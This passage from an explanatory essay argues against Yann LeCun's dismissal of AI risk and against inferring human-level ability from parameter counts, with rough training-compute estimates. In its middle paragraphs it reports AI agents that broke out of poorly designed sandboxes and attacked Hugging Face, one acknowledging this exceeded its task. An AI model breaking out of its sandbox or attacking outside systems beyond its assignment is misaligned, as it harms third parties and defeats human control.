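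AISI ran these tests under controlled conditions, explicitly instructing the models to attack and giving them the access they needed. The tests measure what a model can do when told to, not what it would do unprompted. But a person can give a model such instructions, so ranking below a cat does not show that a model is harmless.

LeCun has partly acknowledged these skills. In October 2026 he told reporters in Seoul that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and mostly replays knowledge that people have accumulated, but he made an exception for mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Software is a large exception because breaking into a computer network requires little besides software skills.

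LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that incidents like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face are "totally preventable", and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. He may well be right that better sandboxes would have stopped the attack. But that would mean people already need to get better at controlling AI systems that he ranks below a cat, which is hard to reconcile with treating control as a problem for later.

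His further claim that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" is harder to defend. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and one agent wrote that breaking into outside systems went beyond its task.

None of this shows that superhuman AI is close or that AI will wipe out humanity. But language models can do serious damage even if LeCun is right that they are "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence, as he argued in Paris in September 2026, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

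### As many parameters as synapses, so human-level?

Suppose a company builds a model with 100 trillion parameters, about as many as a human brain has synapses. Someone might argue that the model will have human-level ability because the brain does with that many adjustable connections.

The first weakness in these inferences is that the number of synapses can't by itself produce an adult's abilities, since young children have more synapses than adults. At most, it is one of several things those abilities depend on, along with how the synapses are connected and what the person has learned.

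The inference fails for the model because it would apply even if the company had never trained the model, and an untrained model is useless at any size.

A more careful version assumes that the company trains the model well. That would be a huge undertaking. A common rule of thumb from research at DeepMind in 2022 is to use about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which gives 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens here, or about 130 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, training would take:

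6 × 10¹⁴ × (2 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 10³⁰ operations

This is about four million times as many as GPT-3 needed. The estimate assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, and better methods might greatly reduce it.

Such a model might be extraordinarily capable, but the number of synapses would not be the reason to expect this. The argument assumes that one parameter is roughly equivalent to one synapse, and estimates of that ratio differ by orders of magnitude. This inference lacks evidence, whereas the version without training is wrong. Results from smaller models trained in a similar way would be a much better guide, because those models have the same kind of parts as the larger one.

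"Human-level" is also too vague a conclusion, since a model could surpass nearly everyone at mathematics and still be unable to read a clock reliably. Nor does a system have to be worse than a person because it has far fewer parameters than a brain has synapses, since it may still be better at a particular task. LeCun gave Manyika the example of a $30 gadget that can beat a person at chess.
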